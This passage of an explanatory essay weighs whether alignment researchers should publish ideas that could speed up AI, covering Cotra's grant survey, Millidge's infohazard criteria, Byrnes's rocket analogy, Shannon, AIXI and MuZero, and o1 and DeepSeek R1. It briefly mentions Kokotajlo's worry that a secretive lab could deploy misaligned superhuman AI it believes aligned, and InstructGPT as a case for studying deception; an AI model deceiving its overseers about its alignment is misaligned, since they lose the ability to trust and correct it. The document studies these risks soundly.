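Twenty-five of the 30 were favourable to the idea, but when Cotra asked for everyone's first instinct, only 16 liked it and 11 felt torn.

Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, the 25 supporters would still be a narrow majority (53 per cent) of the 47. The larger uncertainty is whether other experts would have answered the same way. Cotra chose the names, although she tried to include academics, AI company staff, policy specialists and people from MIRI. She told them in the invitation that she wanted to launch the programme and thought its benefits outweighed the harm. The survey was not anonymous, and a critic pointed out that she had a lot of influence over funding in the field. Some people may have hesitated to object. Cotra also disclosed that she was married to Christiano, and ARC Evals could not apply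 for the money.

The survey shows that Cotra was not acting against the wishes of most of the people she consulted. But a survey of opinions can't show how much measurement speeds up AI, and this one included no questions about design forecasts.

Some of the written answers are more informative than the totals. Soares chose "No idea". He feared that tests would give a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once they revealed dangerous capabilities. The second concern is a serious problem for Christiano's estimate, because knowledge reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, leaned positive but said his answer depended on what the money paid for. He would oppose a $5 million project to train an advanced model on many game environments, but he thought smaller projects that adjusted existing models for under about $1 million were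 probably good.

Habryka's distinction was hard to draw in practice. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, a forum post by defun (2024), notes that at least two of the grants went to professors who also develop agents. One was $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark at Princeton. The other was $547,452 for a benchmark of web-based tasks, led by a co-founder of a company that builds an open-source programming agent.

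Open Philanthropy's grant programme excluded projects meant to build more capable agents. Max Nadeau, who presented the programme, said that grantees would need to put some effort into a capable agent to see what existing models could do, but that he expected most of their effort to go into measurement. The grants show that the people best able to measure agents are often the people building them, who are well placed to use what they learn. This does not prove that the programme sped up AI. Open Philanthropy later opened another call for proposals that included capability benchmarks, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million.

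### Whether alignment research needs more capable AI

Kaj Sotala went further than Christiano and defended capabilities research itself. In *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (2022), he argues that alignment researchers have to understand how AGI works, and can't do so until the field has made more progress towards it. He had left AI strategy research because each paper depended on assumptions about an AI that nobody could yet describe, and one false assumption might make the whole paper worthless.

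His example was InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that wrote confident nonsense when it couldn't answer a question. Researchers could therefore study something like deception in a real system, and developers had a commercial reason to fix it. Extending the overhang argument to the whole field, Sotala adds that capabilities research would go faster if it started later, when researchers have more computing power and know more neuroscience. Starting early would give alignment researchers more years with systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

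One commenter used made-up numbers to illustrate the choice, asking whether alignment researchers would prefer ten years of work with the right kind of AI available only for the last two, or six years with it available throughout. If a year with the right kind of AI is worth *w* years without it, the first option is worth 8 + 2*w* and the second 6*w*, so the shorter period is better only if *w* is greater than 2.

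Byrnes objects in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* that this means guessing the order of the obstacles to AGI, and he uses Sotala's example of neuroscience. In Sotala's view, better neuroscience would make later progress dangerously fast. But someone who wants the final stage to start soon could equally say that the field needs better neuroscience now. Byrnes also expects AGI to need so little computing power that better chips won't speed up the final stage much. If so, starting that stage early won't spread it over more years.

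Another commenter questioned how much alignment researchers learn from most capabilities work. In the commenter's analogy, an engineer learns very little from finding that a new engine runs better than expected, compared with opening it up and measuring the temperatures and pressures inside. Sotala replied that somebody has to build the engine first. Researchers now have many LLMs to study, and even in 2022 a third commenter thought they could do a great deal without stronger ones. Sotala's argument is therefore strongest for a new kind of AI that researchers can't study using current models, such as the one Byrnes forecasts. But publishing a correct design for that kind of AI could also speed up AI development the most.

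### Training AGI in secret

Byrnes would be pleased if a company discovered a key idea, hid it from competitors and used the extra time for safety. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects secrecy inside a leading company to make things worse. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he predicts that the first company to build AGI will conceal it for months while using it to automate its research. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of those people's warnings to believe.

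Kokotajlo thinks the small group would most likely end up with misaligned superhuman AI that they believed was aligned. If the AI really was aligned, the group would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

He used to oppose openness because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn what is happening whether or not the American public does. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

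Once a company's AI passes certain scores, Kokotajlo wants the company to publish its best internal results and a safety case, which is a written argument for why its systems do not endanger the public. He also wants it to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses. He expects this to put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety case and studying the models. He would still keep terrorists from getting model weights.

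A commenter replied that these measures would reveal a great deal to other American companies and open-source developers. The published results would help them raise money and show them which research directions work. They could also train their own models on a leading model's answers. The Soviet comparison doesn't settle this, because American companies probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union did.

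Another participant answered that people in the industry and their investors probably already know roughly what is going on, while the public has no credible source and can dismiss the rumours as hype. Christiano makes the same point about who learns from published results, and it is more convincing for scores than for methods. Nobody in the exchange estimated the size of the speed-up, though the first commenter asked whether that was the main disagreement.

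Outsiders learn much less than Kokotajlo would like. The METR researcher who wrote for Planned Obsolescence had just helped produce a report on the risk of losing control of AI, using the companies' answers to METR's questions. METR had to show in advance how each question related to misalignment, and could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" Amodei supports placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the access employees have, so they could investigate more freely without making the companies' algorithms public.

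By July 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project wanted AI projects to be far more open. They had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The accompanying *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends publishing nearly all algorithms, code and experiments from the leading projects, while keeping model weights and some data secret. It makes a "very rough" guess that about 67 per cent of progress in algorithms would leak under this arrangement, compared with 47 per cent if researchers worked inside guarded sites but could go home, and 14 per cent if they could neither leave nor send information out.

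Some people who favor publishing are willing to leak more information about AI capabilities because they fear bad regulation more than secret AI projects. They also think a company would have less reason to develop a dangerous algorithm if its competitors would get it immediately.

The proposal depends on an agreement between the United States and China to limit the pace of AI development. It protects against leaks mainly by stopping developers from finding new algorithms. Without such an agreement, a company that read about a promising architecture could start building it the same day.

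## The case that most feared ideas are wrong or already known

Byrnes and Christiano disagree about what to publish, but both assume that alignment researchers sometimes have information that would help AI developers. Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, the company with the "Internal Infohazard Policy", thinks this is much rarer than people in the field believe. He joined the field convinced that such ideas should stay secret, but in an August 2023 essay he explains why he turned against secrecy after seeing how it worked.

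He still makes exceptions. Someone who discovers a completely new technique that speeds up training a hundredfold should generally not share it. Otherwise, he thinks people should call an idea hazardous only if they have strong empirical evidence for all of the following:

1. The idea advances capabilities substantially, meaning by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
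2. It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
3. The machine learning community does not already know about it.
4. It is purely a capabilities idea, with no implications for safety.

These conditions would clear almost every design forecast for publication. A forecaster has no finished system to test, so they can't show that the design works at scale. Most forecasters in alignment research also have a safety purpose, so their ideas are not purely about capabilities.

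### How secrecy could produce false alarms

An author who keeps an idea private never hears from critics that it is wrong or that someone has already tried it. The author also has little reason to do the slow work of checking the literature if they don't plan to pursue the idea. They go on believing that it is new and powerful, and may conclude that dangerous ideas are easy to find.

Millidge thinks status makes this worse. People who say they have a dangerous idea imply that they are clever and responsible, and nobody can show otherwise without seeing the idea. He compares this to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced share. Inside an organisation, access to secrets can become a status symbol, and leaders can defend a decision by saying that their reasons are secret.

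Experiments would correct many of these mistakes. In machine learning, many clever ideas have failed and many apparently stupid ones have worked, so people can't easily judge an idea just by hearing it. But Millidge says alignment researchers often have neither the desire nor the ability to run careful tests, and others may look down on them for doing capabilities work.

His evidence is personal observation. He writes that he often heard people call an idea extremely hazardous, then learned what it was and recognised something that had been in the public literature for several years, with mixed results. He doesn't name the ideas or say how many there were. The ideas he heard may also be unrepresentative, because someone with a really dangerous idea would have had more reason not to tell him.

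Status can't explain every secret either, since people who never mention an idea gain no admiration for having it. Byrnes does mention having secret ideas, but he acknowledges in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* that they may be wrong, so his claims are more modest than the ones Millidge describes.

A commenter on *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a forum post about the essay, agreed that feedback is poor. People can misjudge hazards for a very long time without noticing. This includes people who publish too freely, because a company that uses their idea may never tell them.

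### Gaps in the literature

Negative results are hard to publish. A doctoral student who tries a simple idea and fails will usually move on without writing a paper, and the next student may do the same. Millidge therefore warns that an apparent gap in the literature may be a "dead-zone" of failed projects. Somebody is more likely to have already tested an idea if it is simple to test.

He adds that capabilities research resembles an efficient market, in which people quickly find and use any easy gain. The field has far more researchers than alignment, and they get quicker feedback from experiments and build on one another's work. An outsider who thinks of an improvement should expect that someone has already tried it and found that it doesn't work or isn't worth the trouble.

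But a failed project shows only that the idea didn't work under the conditions at the time. An idea that failed on a small model could succeed on a larger one, and the students who abandoned it would have left no record for others to reconsider.

There may also be fewer competitors than there seem to be. One alignment researcher counted about 50 papers on robustness, the ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs, at a major machine learning conference in 2022. Most dealt with present-day applications, and the researcher guessed that only about ten competitors were doing the kind of robustness work that matters for superintelligence.

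*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a 2026 forum post, points out that some people use the efficient-market argument inconsistently. They want to make AI better at the kinds of reasoning that alignment research needs, and say this is easy because companies have neglected it. When asked whether the work will speed up AI in general, they answer that companies have already found all the easy gains. The author thinks these claims can't both be true if the reasoning that alignment research needs overlaps with the reasoning that general AI progress needs.

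A critic of the post replied by imagining one of the last speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, who wants LLMs to speak it. That person could greatly improve a model's Ainu even if they couldn't improve its general reasoning. Companies can miss large gains in areas they aren't working on. The efficient-market argument is therefore strongest for improvements to LLMs, where companies spend most of their effort, and weaker for a theory of how the cortex learns.

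### A feared idea that worked

When a reader of the forum post about Millidge's essay asked for examples of these supposedly dangerous ideas, another participant suggested chain of thought. The participant had heard that people at Conjecture considered it hazardous shortly before academics published papers on it. Connor Leahy, who led the open-source group EleutherAI before running Conjecture, has said that EleutherAI discovered the technique first and kept it secret for a time.

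Gwern, a writer who has traced the technique's history, credits other people. In July 2020, players of the text game AI Dungeon and early users of GPT-3 found that the model failed most simple multiplication problems but could solve them if a fictional character worked through the steps. GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed this widely, and EleutherAI and several academic groups later rediscovered it. The LessWrong post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* contains an early public example, which *The Atlantic* covered in April 2026.

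On this account, the idea was already public, as Millidge would expect, but it was also right. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* notes that "let's think step by step" looked like a fairly harmless way to get better answers, yet it led to reasoning models. The repeated rediscoveries also show that hobbyists can be familiar with a technique that academics still don't know about.

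People remember this example because the technique succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate what proportion of feared ideas work. Millidge says most of them are "big, if true" and turn out not to be true. Even if he is right, the few exceptions could justify a lot of secrecy.

Suppose that 300 people work on alignment research and that publishing one feared idea in 100 would bring AGI forward by six months. On average, publishing a feared idea then brings AGI forward by nearly two days, which loses about 550 person-days of alignment research. Secrecy is worthwhile if it takes less than that from the field per idea. If only one idea in 10,000 would have this effect, the loss falls to about five and a half person-days, and feedback from a critic who knows the literature might save the author that much time. Nobody has measured the real proportion.

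### Rockets and aircraft

Byrnes replied to the essay with an analogy to a world that has modern aircraft but has not yet invented rockets. Early rockets would perform far worse than aircraft, and for a long time they wouldn't work at all, because they need parts that nobody has invented, such as rocket fuel. Inventing the fuel would be important progress, but it would not improve any aircraft.

In the analogy, the aircraft are today's machine learning systems and the rocket is an AI based on a different basic approach. Byrnes thinks the most hazardous AI work on earth is done by obscure theoretical neuroscientists whose models don't do anything very impressive. Each may find one piece of how the brain works, and that piece may do nothing remarkable without the others. If people called an idea hazardous only after it had worked at scale, they would publish the pieces freely and notice the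 danger only when someone put them together.

This objection matters less if Herd is right that the first dangerous AI will be an extended LLM, because developers can add memory or error-checking to an existing model and see whether it improves. The rocket-fuel analogy also makes claims of danger harder to refute, since anyone with a failed theory can say it is hazardous even though it has done nothing impressive.

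Millidge worked closer to mainstream capabilities research than Byrnes did, at a company that Byrnes understood to want a lead in some aspects of AI. Byrnes accepts that the four conditions might have been an improvement there, but objects to them as a general rule.

### Whether others will publish the idea anyway

Byrnes would also replace the condition that an idea have no safety use. He would instead ask whether capabilities researchers will discover and publish the idea, if it is true, before anyone builds transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly). If so, he would wait, as with Secret Knowledge X, even if the idea has some value for alignment.

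Some people argue that if a developer will publish an idea next month anyway, publishing it today does little harm. It also does little good, because alignment researchers gain only a month.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects "others will do it soon" as a reason to advance capabilities. It says that anyone who sees more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI should demand much stronger evidence before speeding up public progress towards it. Millidge instead places the burden of proof on the person who wants secrecy. When nobody has good evidence about an idea, Millidge's rule leads to publishing it, while the paper's rule leads to withholding it.

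Short lead times can also matter more than they seem to. A participant in *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a 2024 forum thread about discoveries nobody else was close to making, imagined a field in which researchers must make one important discovery a year, in a fixed order. If someone makes next year's discovery now, every later one also arrives a year early, but AI development is less orderly than this.

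### Many contributors or a few compact ideas

Millidge believes secrecy encourages a "great man" view of science, in which a lone genius solves the whole problem. He thinks progress in almost every field comes from many people building on one another's results. His example is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012. He argues that if only the experts of that year had been allowed to know about later advances, almost everyone who has since contributed would have been kept out of the field.

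For the same reason, he doubts that a circle of trusted reviewers could replace open criticism. The reviewers would be overloaded, and most of the important insights would probably come from people outside the circle. Einstein was a patent clerk, and he could not have made his discoveries if a few elite professors had kept theoretical physics to themselves.

One commenter replied that openness also helps capabilities researchers, who have more people and money and so may use a shared insight faster than alignment researchers can. Secrecy may be inefficient, but the commenter thought it might be the only advantage available to a small community competing with a much larger one. Millidge concludes from the same imbalance that alignment researchers have to share more freely if they are to catch up.

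Another participant in *The problem with infohazards as a concept* argued that the number of contributors was irrelevant. A few compact ideas, such as quantum mechanics, make a whole field possible. Working out their consequences takes many people, but that work is more straightforward and they can do it in parallel. If AI needs another such idea, a small group could find it, and publishing it would let thousands of engineers work out the consequences.

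The post's author answered that putting a theory into practice may matter more than the theory itself. Steelmakers succeeded long before anyone had a good theory of steel, and the deep learning revolution came largely from adding computing power and data.

Someone then suggested Claude Shannon's information theory, published in 1948, as a test case. Before Shannon, most engineers assumed that each kind of information needed its own kind of transmission equipment. He showed that every channel has a capacity, *C*, measured in bits per second, and that every source produces information at some rate, *H*. If *H* is less than *C*, a suitable code can make errors as rare as the user wants.

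The closest earlier work was about 20 years old, and nobody seems to have come much closer in the meantime. By contrast, the inventors of the transistor, also at Bell Labs, worried that a university laboratory such as Purdue's would invent it first.

A sceptic asked what practical task would have taken at least five years longer without Shannon. The discussion turned to error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so the receiver can repair mistakes. The sceptic pointed out that telegraph operators could repair a garbled word from its context. That doesn't work for an encrypted message, which a single error can turn into nonsense. Shannon worked on cryptography during the war, so he may have been among the first people to need such codes.

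Another commenter thought that without Richard Hamming's error-correcting code of 1950, engineers would soon have invented something nearly as good. They could have protected four bits by sending them twice with a check bit each time, which takes ten bits instead of the seven Hamming's code needs. The commenter considered this 30 per cent saving negligible when the cost of a transistor was halving every two or three years.

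Shannon's defender replied that Hamming had shared an office with Shannon. Efficient codes would also have been valuable on the noisy transatlantic telegraph cables of the nineteenth century, and clerks could have applied them by hand, but nobody had invented them.

The 2024 thread *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* didn't settle how soon others would have matched Shannon's work. One participant suggested that the field may have been "ripe and ready", with competitors who never got the chance to publish. Another thought that others might have published Shannon's first results at about the same time, but that he founded a subfield and largely completed it in one go, which usually takes five to ten people between five and 20 years. If the second participant is right, a complete theory can save developers years even when its central insight alone would have saved them only months.

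Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance show that publishing an original and correct idea can also have very little effect. Scientists neglected the laws for decades, until several others rediscovered them, so Mendel's publication hardly sped up the field.

Shannon's case is strong evidence that small groups sometimes make decisive discoveries, though participants chose him because he was exceptional. They came closest to agreeing that it matters whether other people recognise the problem. Several teams were looking for something like the transistor, but few people realised there was a general theory of communication to find. Byrnes's question about the cortex is more like the transistor, since many neuroscientists are working on it, though they haven't agreed on an answer.

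### Which of the four conditions hold up

The most useful condition to check is that developers don't already know the idea, because authors can search the literature privately and so correct one of the mistakes Millidge describes without revealing anything. But finding the idea in an old paper doesn't prove that repeating it is safe. Byrnes expects that someone has already proposed whatever new paradigm AI needs and that it hasn't caught on. If so, the danger depends on who repeats it and in what form. Authors should therefore ask whether teams able to use the idea take it seriously.

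Requiring a substantial advance also makes sense, but the median NeurIPS paper is a poor measure of one. Many papers improve a test score without bringing AGI noticeably closer. Part of a new paradigm might bring AGI closer even if it didn't improve any score. Expected lead time is a better measure, although it is harder to estimate.

When someone proposes an improvement to LLMs, it is reasonable to ask for evidence that it works at scale. For a new paradigm, that evidence would come too late, but whoever proposes it could still offer weaker evidence, such as a small demonstration or a prediction about the brain that experiments confirm. Without any such evidence, other researchers have little reason to accept that the idea is dangerous.

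The requirement that an idea have no safety value before it is withheld is too strict. Byrnes's Secret Knowledge X is useful for alignment by definition, and publishing it could still leave the field with years less time. A hundredfold speed-up in training would help safety researchers run more experiments, yet Millidge himself would generally keep it private. Byrnes's question about timing works better because it accounts for what alignment researchers lose by waiting. To answer it, an author has to guess when someone else would publish the idea, and people still disagree about when someone else would have published Shannon's theory, more than 75 years after it appeared.

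## Whether tested suggestions are riskier to publish than theory

Millidge's demand for evidence at scale implies that an idea becomes dangerous to publish once someone has tested it, and that researchers can publish almost all theory freely. Byrnes's rocket analogy suggests the opposite. They disagree partly about how much work a developer must do to find out whether an idea is good.

### How cheaply a developer can check an idea

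A checkable suggestion is an idea specific enough that a developer can test with little effort whether it improves a system. The same idea can become more checkable over time. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff published a theory of ideal prediction, now known as Solomonoff induction. The ideal predictor uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so one that is ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. No real computer can carry out the whole procedure.

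More than 60 years later, *q0* (2026) draws a practical lesson from this theory. Language-model developers are running short of new text, so they train on the same text many times. *q0* proposes training a varied population of models and combining their predictions, instead of refining a single model through hundreds of passes. By the paper's measure of error, the baseline would need 12.9 times as much text to match this method.

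The table follows this idea from theorem to code. The forecast and the code release are imagined.

| What an author publishes | Example | What a developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about ideal agents or predictors | A proof that a weighted mixture of all programs predicts well | Invent a practical version, build it and test it |
| An argued forecast | "As text runs out, many varied models will beat one refined model" | Choose among many designs that fit the forecast |
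| A specific design change | Instructions for training the population and combining its predictions | Write the code, choose the settings and run it |
| A small experiment | A report that the change made training 12.9 times as data-efficient | Reproduce the result, then try it at a larger scale |
| Working code | The program and settings behind the result | Run it |

Working code saves other developers from writing it themselves and helps them judge whether a method works. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind notes that different implementations of the same learning algorithm often perform very differently. A developer who builds a method from a written description and gets a poor result can't tell whether the idea or their implementation is at fault. Running the author's own code removes most of that doubt.

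A design change usually takes fewer resources to check than a forecast, but one that shows its benefits only in the largest training runs may take more than a forecast about small runs. Ranking ideas by the resources needed to check them also leaves out how much they matter. A theorem that takes a great deal of work to check may still matter more than a program that anyone can run.

### Why developers ignore most theory

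Developers can make progress without understanding why their systems work. They usually test changes to a system on a benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks, and keep the changes that raise the score. Nguyen thinks this close link between testing and improvement explains why AI has advanced so quickly with so little theory. A theorem about ideal agents doesn't include a change that developers can test this way.

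Theorems also tend to assume simpler conditions than developers face. A neural network may have trillions of adjustable numbers, and its training data are too messy to meet the assumptions that make proofs possible. Some older theory wrongly suggested that very large models would generalise badly and that gradient descent would get stuck on poor solutions. A developer who believed this would not have pursued deep learning.

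Developers do use some theory. Nguyen's examples include work on imaginary networks of infinite width, which predicts how the best training settings change as a real network grows. A developer can try the predicted setting the same day. He also describes the present neglect of theory as historically contingent, because theory guided much of machine learning before deep learning took over. Theory might do so again under the kind of new paradigm Byrnes expects.

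Agent foundations is at the theoretical end of the scale. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair says he spends his working day reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. He wants to understand powerful agents, which don't exist yet, and he struggles to see how an experiment would be relevant. When people ask what experiments he plans, it feels to him like being asked why he hasn't "soldered up a prototype". If he can't name a test, an engineer at an AI company is unlikely to find one quickly.

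One reader objected that theories of agency can be tested on humans and current AI models, and that a theory that applies to neither probably won't describe the first AGI. The reader added that people remember the pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that never did. If this criticism is right, most agent foundations work is safe to publish because it is of little use. A theorist who answers the criticism by connecting a theory to current models also makes the theory easier for developers to check.

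A new benchmark can have the same effect on other people's theories. Nguyen suggests that AI systems may still be poor at learning continuously over long periods partly because there is no strong benchmark for it. Suppose a safety researcher built one to study the goal drift that worries Herd. Even if the researcher proposed no design, anyone with an old theory of continual learning could then test it easily.

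### A rough estimate for three kinds of disclosure

The five steps from forecast to speed-up can be shortened to a product of four numbers:

expected speed-up = chance the idea is right × chance that publication leads a capable team to test it × lead time × share of overall progress the idea governs

The second number covers both noticing the idea and spending money on it. The fourth number is included because getting one idea a month early rarely brings powerful AI a month closer. A proved theorem is already true, so for theorems "right" means the result leads to a better AI system.

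The values below are invented to show how the formula behaves, and they assume 30-day months.

| | Theorem about ideal agents | Tested change with code | Theoretical piece of a new paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance it is right | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance publication leads to a test | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Lead time | 24 months | 6 months | 120 months |
| Share of progress governed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
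| Expected speed-up | 0.1 days | 3.6 days | 3.6 days |

Publishing the tested change does about 33 times as much harm as publishing the theorem. The theoretical piece of a new paradigm does as much harm as the tested change, although it is one-eighth as likely to be right and one twenty-fifth as likely to be tested. If its chance of being tested rose from 2 to 3 per cent, its expected speed-up would be 5.4 days, and publishing it would do more harm than publishing the tested change.

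The average loss is the same in both cases, but the risks are very different. Publishing the tested change carries a 40 per cent chance of losing nine days, while publishing the piece of a paradigm carries a 1 in 500 chance of losing five years. If 100 researchers each published such a piece, and the outcomes were independent, there would be an 82 per cent chance that none did any harm. A long record of harmless theory papers is therefore weak evidence that the next one is safe.

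A lead time of ten years also assumes that AI developers are at least ten years from superintelligence. If they will build it from LLMs in three years regardless, publishing the piece of a paradigm can't bring superintelligence forward by five years. Cutting the lead time to 36 months reduces the expected speed-up to 1.1 days, and the share of progress should probably fall too, because the paradigm would arrive too late to affect much. The expected speed-up from the tested change stays at 3.6 days. Someone who shares Herd's forecast of extended LLMs should therefore worry more about tested changes, while someone who shares Byrnes's forecast has reason to worry about certain kinds of theory.

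None of these inputs was measured. Doubling all four numbers for the theorem multiplies its result by 16, to about 1.7 days, so moderate errors could remove most of the gap between the first two columns.

### Who publishes the idea

Byrnes asks what exactly an author plans to say, to whom and in what context. If a random person correctly named the paradigm shift that AI needs, he thinks it would probably do no harm, because people make such claims all the time and nobody listens. It might be different if the person were a leader in the field giving a keynote talk at NeurIPS, controlled a source of AI funding, or were unusually good at explaining things. Releasing code that runs immediately and beats existing systems might also make a difference.

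In the formula, all of these change the chance of a test. For the theoretical piece of a new paradigm in the table, the expected speed-up is about 26 minutes if the idea comes from a stranger with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a capable team to test it. If the same idea comes from a keynote speaker with a 1 in 5 chance, the expected speed-up is 36 days.

Safety researchers need clear accounts of how future AI systems might work, but that clarity could also help persuade developers to take the ideas seriously. A little-known author can't rely on obscurity to prevent this, because someone better known may repeat the idea years later.

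### What theory has contributed to working systems

David Manheim argued in 2023 for more spending on mathematical safety research. He wrote that, at worst, such research carries little risk because it is among the safety work least relevant to capabilities, but he gave no examples. Earlier in the same essay, he wrote that many experimental safety projects investigate problems that theorists had identified years before. If safety researchers can use theory to decide what to test, developers could do the same.

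One of Manheim's readers found that thinking about agent foundations often led "queasily close" to ideas that seemed useful for capabilities, and kept several of them private for more than a year. The reader asked how anyone could tell in advance whether a study of hypothetical planning methods would help people build better planners. Manheim's comparison may still be sound, since he was ranking theory against other safety work. The developers of H3 and Hyena, two language-model designs, drew on interpretability experiments rather than agent foundations.

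Cole Wyeth would like theory to reach developers sooner. Wyeth is a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo who works on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method, then considers every possible sequence of future actions and chooses the one with the highest expected total reward. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is impossible to run.

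Wyeth thinks decision theory from five years ago should typically become a paper today at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. He argues that if an alignment method depends on a decision theory, somebody has to test the theory before developers can use the method. He also suggests that this kind of progress may be good for alignment overall, because developers who built a system from theory would know what its parts were doing. If decision theory did typically become ICML papers within five years, the chance of a test in the first column of the table would be far above 1 per cent. At 30 per cent, the theorem's expected speed-up would be 3.2 days, nearly as much as that of the tested change with code.

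Wyeth's standards for a useful theory also help separate the checkable theories from the rest. A theory's conclusions should still hold after small changes to its definitions, and an agent should be able to learn from experience whatever the theory leaves open. Developers should also be able to train a version of it with gradient descent, since almost all modern machine learning works that way. Solomonoff induction does well by these standards. Logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, does worse, because Wyeth can't see how to make a trainable version. Theories about choosing a whole policy in a world that can read it are common in agent foundations. Wyeth knows of no practical application for them, so by this account they are among the safest theories to publish at present.

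As evidence that AIXI has practical value, Wyeth says it "pretty obviously" inspired MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero's three networks. The first turns the system's observations into an internal state. The second predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward for any action, and the third estimates which actions are promising and how well the game will go. Before each move, MuZero uses these predictions to search through possible futures. It matched the earlier system AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and it beat the best previous system on 42 of 57 Atari games.

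AIXI and MuZero both learn a model of the world and search through it for reward. But Schrittwieser and colleagues do not credit AIXI, and none of their 49 references is by Hutter. They say MuZero builds on AlphaZero and name value prediction networks, a 2017 design, as perhaps its closest precursor. An important difference is that AIXI tries to predict everything it will observe, whereas MuZero's designers saved effort by having it predict only what matters for choosing an action.

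AIXI and MuZero are indirectly connected. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first version of AIXI that a computer could feasibly run, using a form of tree search. They wrote that until then it had been unclear whether the theory could lead to practical algorithms. One of them, David Silver, became a lead contributor to MuZero ten years later. Silver may have brought ideas from this work to MuZero, but that is hard to establish, because people can absorb an idea without citing it and can also arrive at the same design independently. MuZero is therefore poor evidence that publishing AIXI sped up AI.

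*q0* is better evidence that old theory can shape a practical method, because the paper names Solomonoff induction as a motivation. But machine learning researchers have long combined the predictions of several models without using Solomonoff's theory, so the theory may have suggested the method or merely justified it. A gain in one test setting doesn't show that the leading companies will get the same benefit.

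Wyeth helped start AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI. It is more willing to publish than MIRI was in 2018, largely because it thinks powerful AI will probably arrive too soon for its theory to speed up capabilities. When a reader asked what the lab would do about discoveries that made AI more capable, one member conceded that the worry was "not entirely unfounded", because people who had thought a lot about agent foundations or AIXI had arguably played key roles at the companies building the largest models, and a startup called Q Labs wanted to create AIXI itself. The member added that engineers usually get something working before anybody has a theory of it, and that only useless alignment research carries no risk of advancing capabilities.

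The first of those concessions is an example of the attention route, since a theory can draw talented people into AI even if no product uses its theorems. The formula covers only the idea route.

### What developers could learn from o1

A developer can gain from hearing that a method works even if the inventor keeps the details secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the mathematics olympiad. It also said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that performance kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think.

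Competitors now knew roughly which approach to investigate and that more computing power would increase ability, but they still didn't know the training method. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had published little explicit information about it. Observers thought OpenAI had used human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning.

This much could be valuable to a rival company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company can test reinforcement learning on chains of thought for $5 million and would gain $20 million if it worked. If its managers think the chance of success is 20 per cent, the expected gain is $4 million, so they don't run the test. After OpenAI's announcement they raise their estimate to 80 per cent. The expected gain is now $16 million, so they go ahead. They are also less likely to give up if the first attempt fails, as early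 attempts at chain of thought sometimes did.

DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1 and disclosed far more about its method than OpenAI had. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated to cover R1) explains that DeepSeek first trained an ordinary language model by reinforcement learning alone to produce R1-Zero. The reward was based on simple rules. A program checked whether the final answer was correct or ran the code the model had written, and the model also had to put its reasoning in the right format.

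For each question, the training algorithm compares several of the model's own answers. If two out of eight are correct and a correct answer earns one point, the average score is 0.25. The algorithm then makes the reasoning behind the two correct answers, which beat the average, more likely and the reasoning behind the other six less likely. R1-Zero learned to reason through this training without any human-written examples, so the ingredient that observers had attributed to o1 was unnecessary.

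R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fixed this. The company started again, training first on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then repeating the reinforcement learning. It then had the model generate many answers, kept the best, and trained on them together with other material, about 800,000 samples in all. A final round of reinforcement learning aimed to make the model more helpful and less harmful. DeepSeek's result was easier to check than OpenAI's, because OpenAI had left out most of its method while DeepSeek published both the design and the finished model's weights.

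R1 came only four months after the o1 announcement, which fits the idea that the announcement helped DeepSeek but doesn't prove it. DeepSeek was already applying reinforcement learning to mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1, when it published the algorithm that compares groups of answers. Outsiders can't tell when R1 would have appeared if OpenAI had said nothing.

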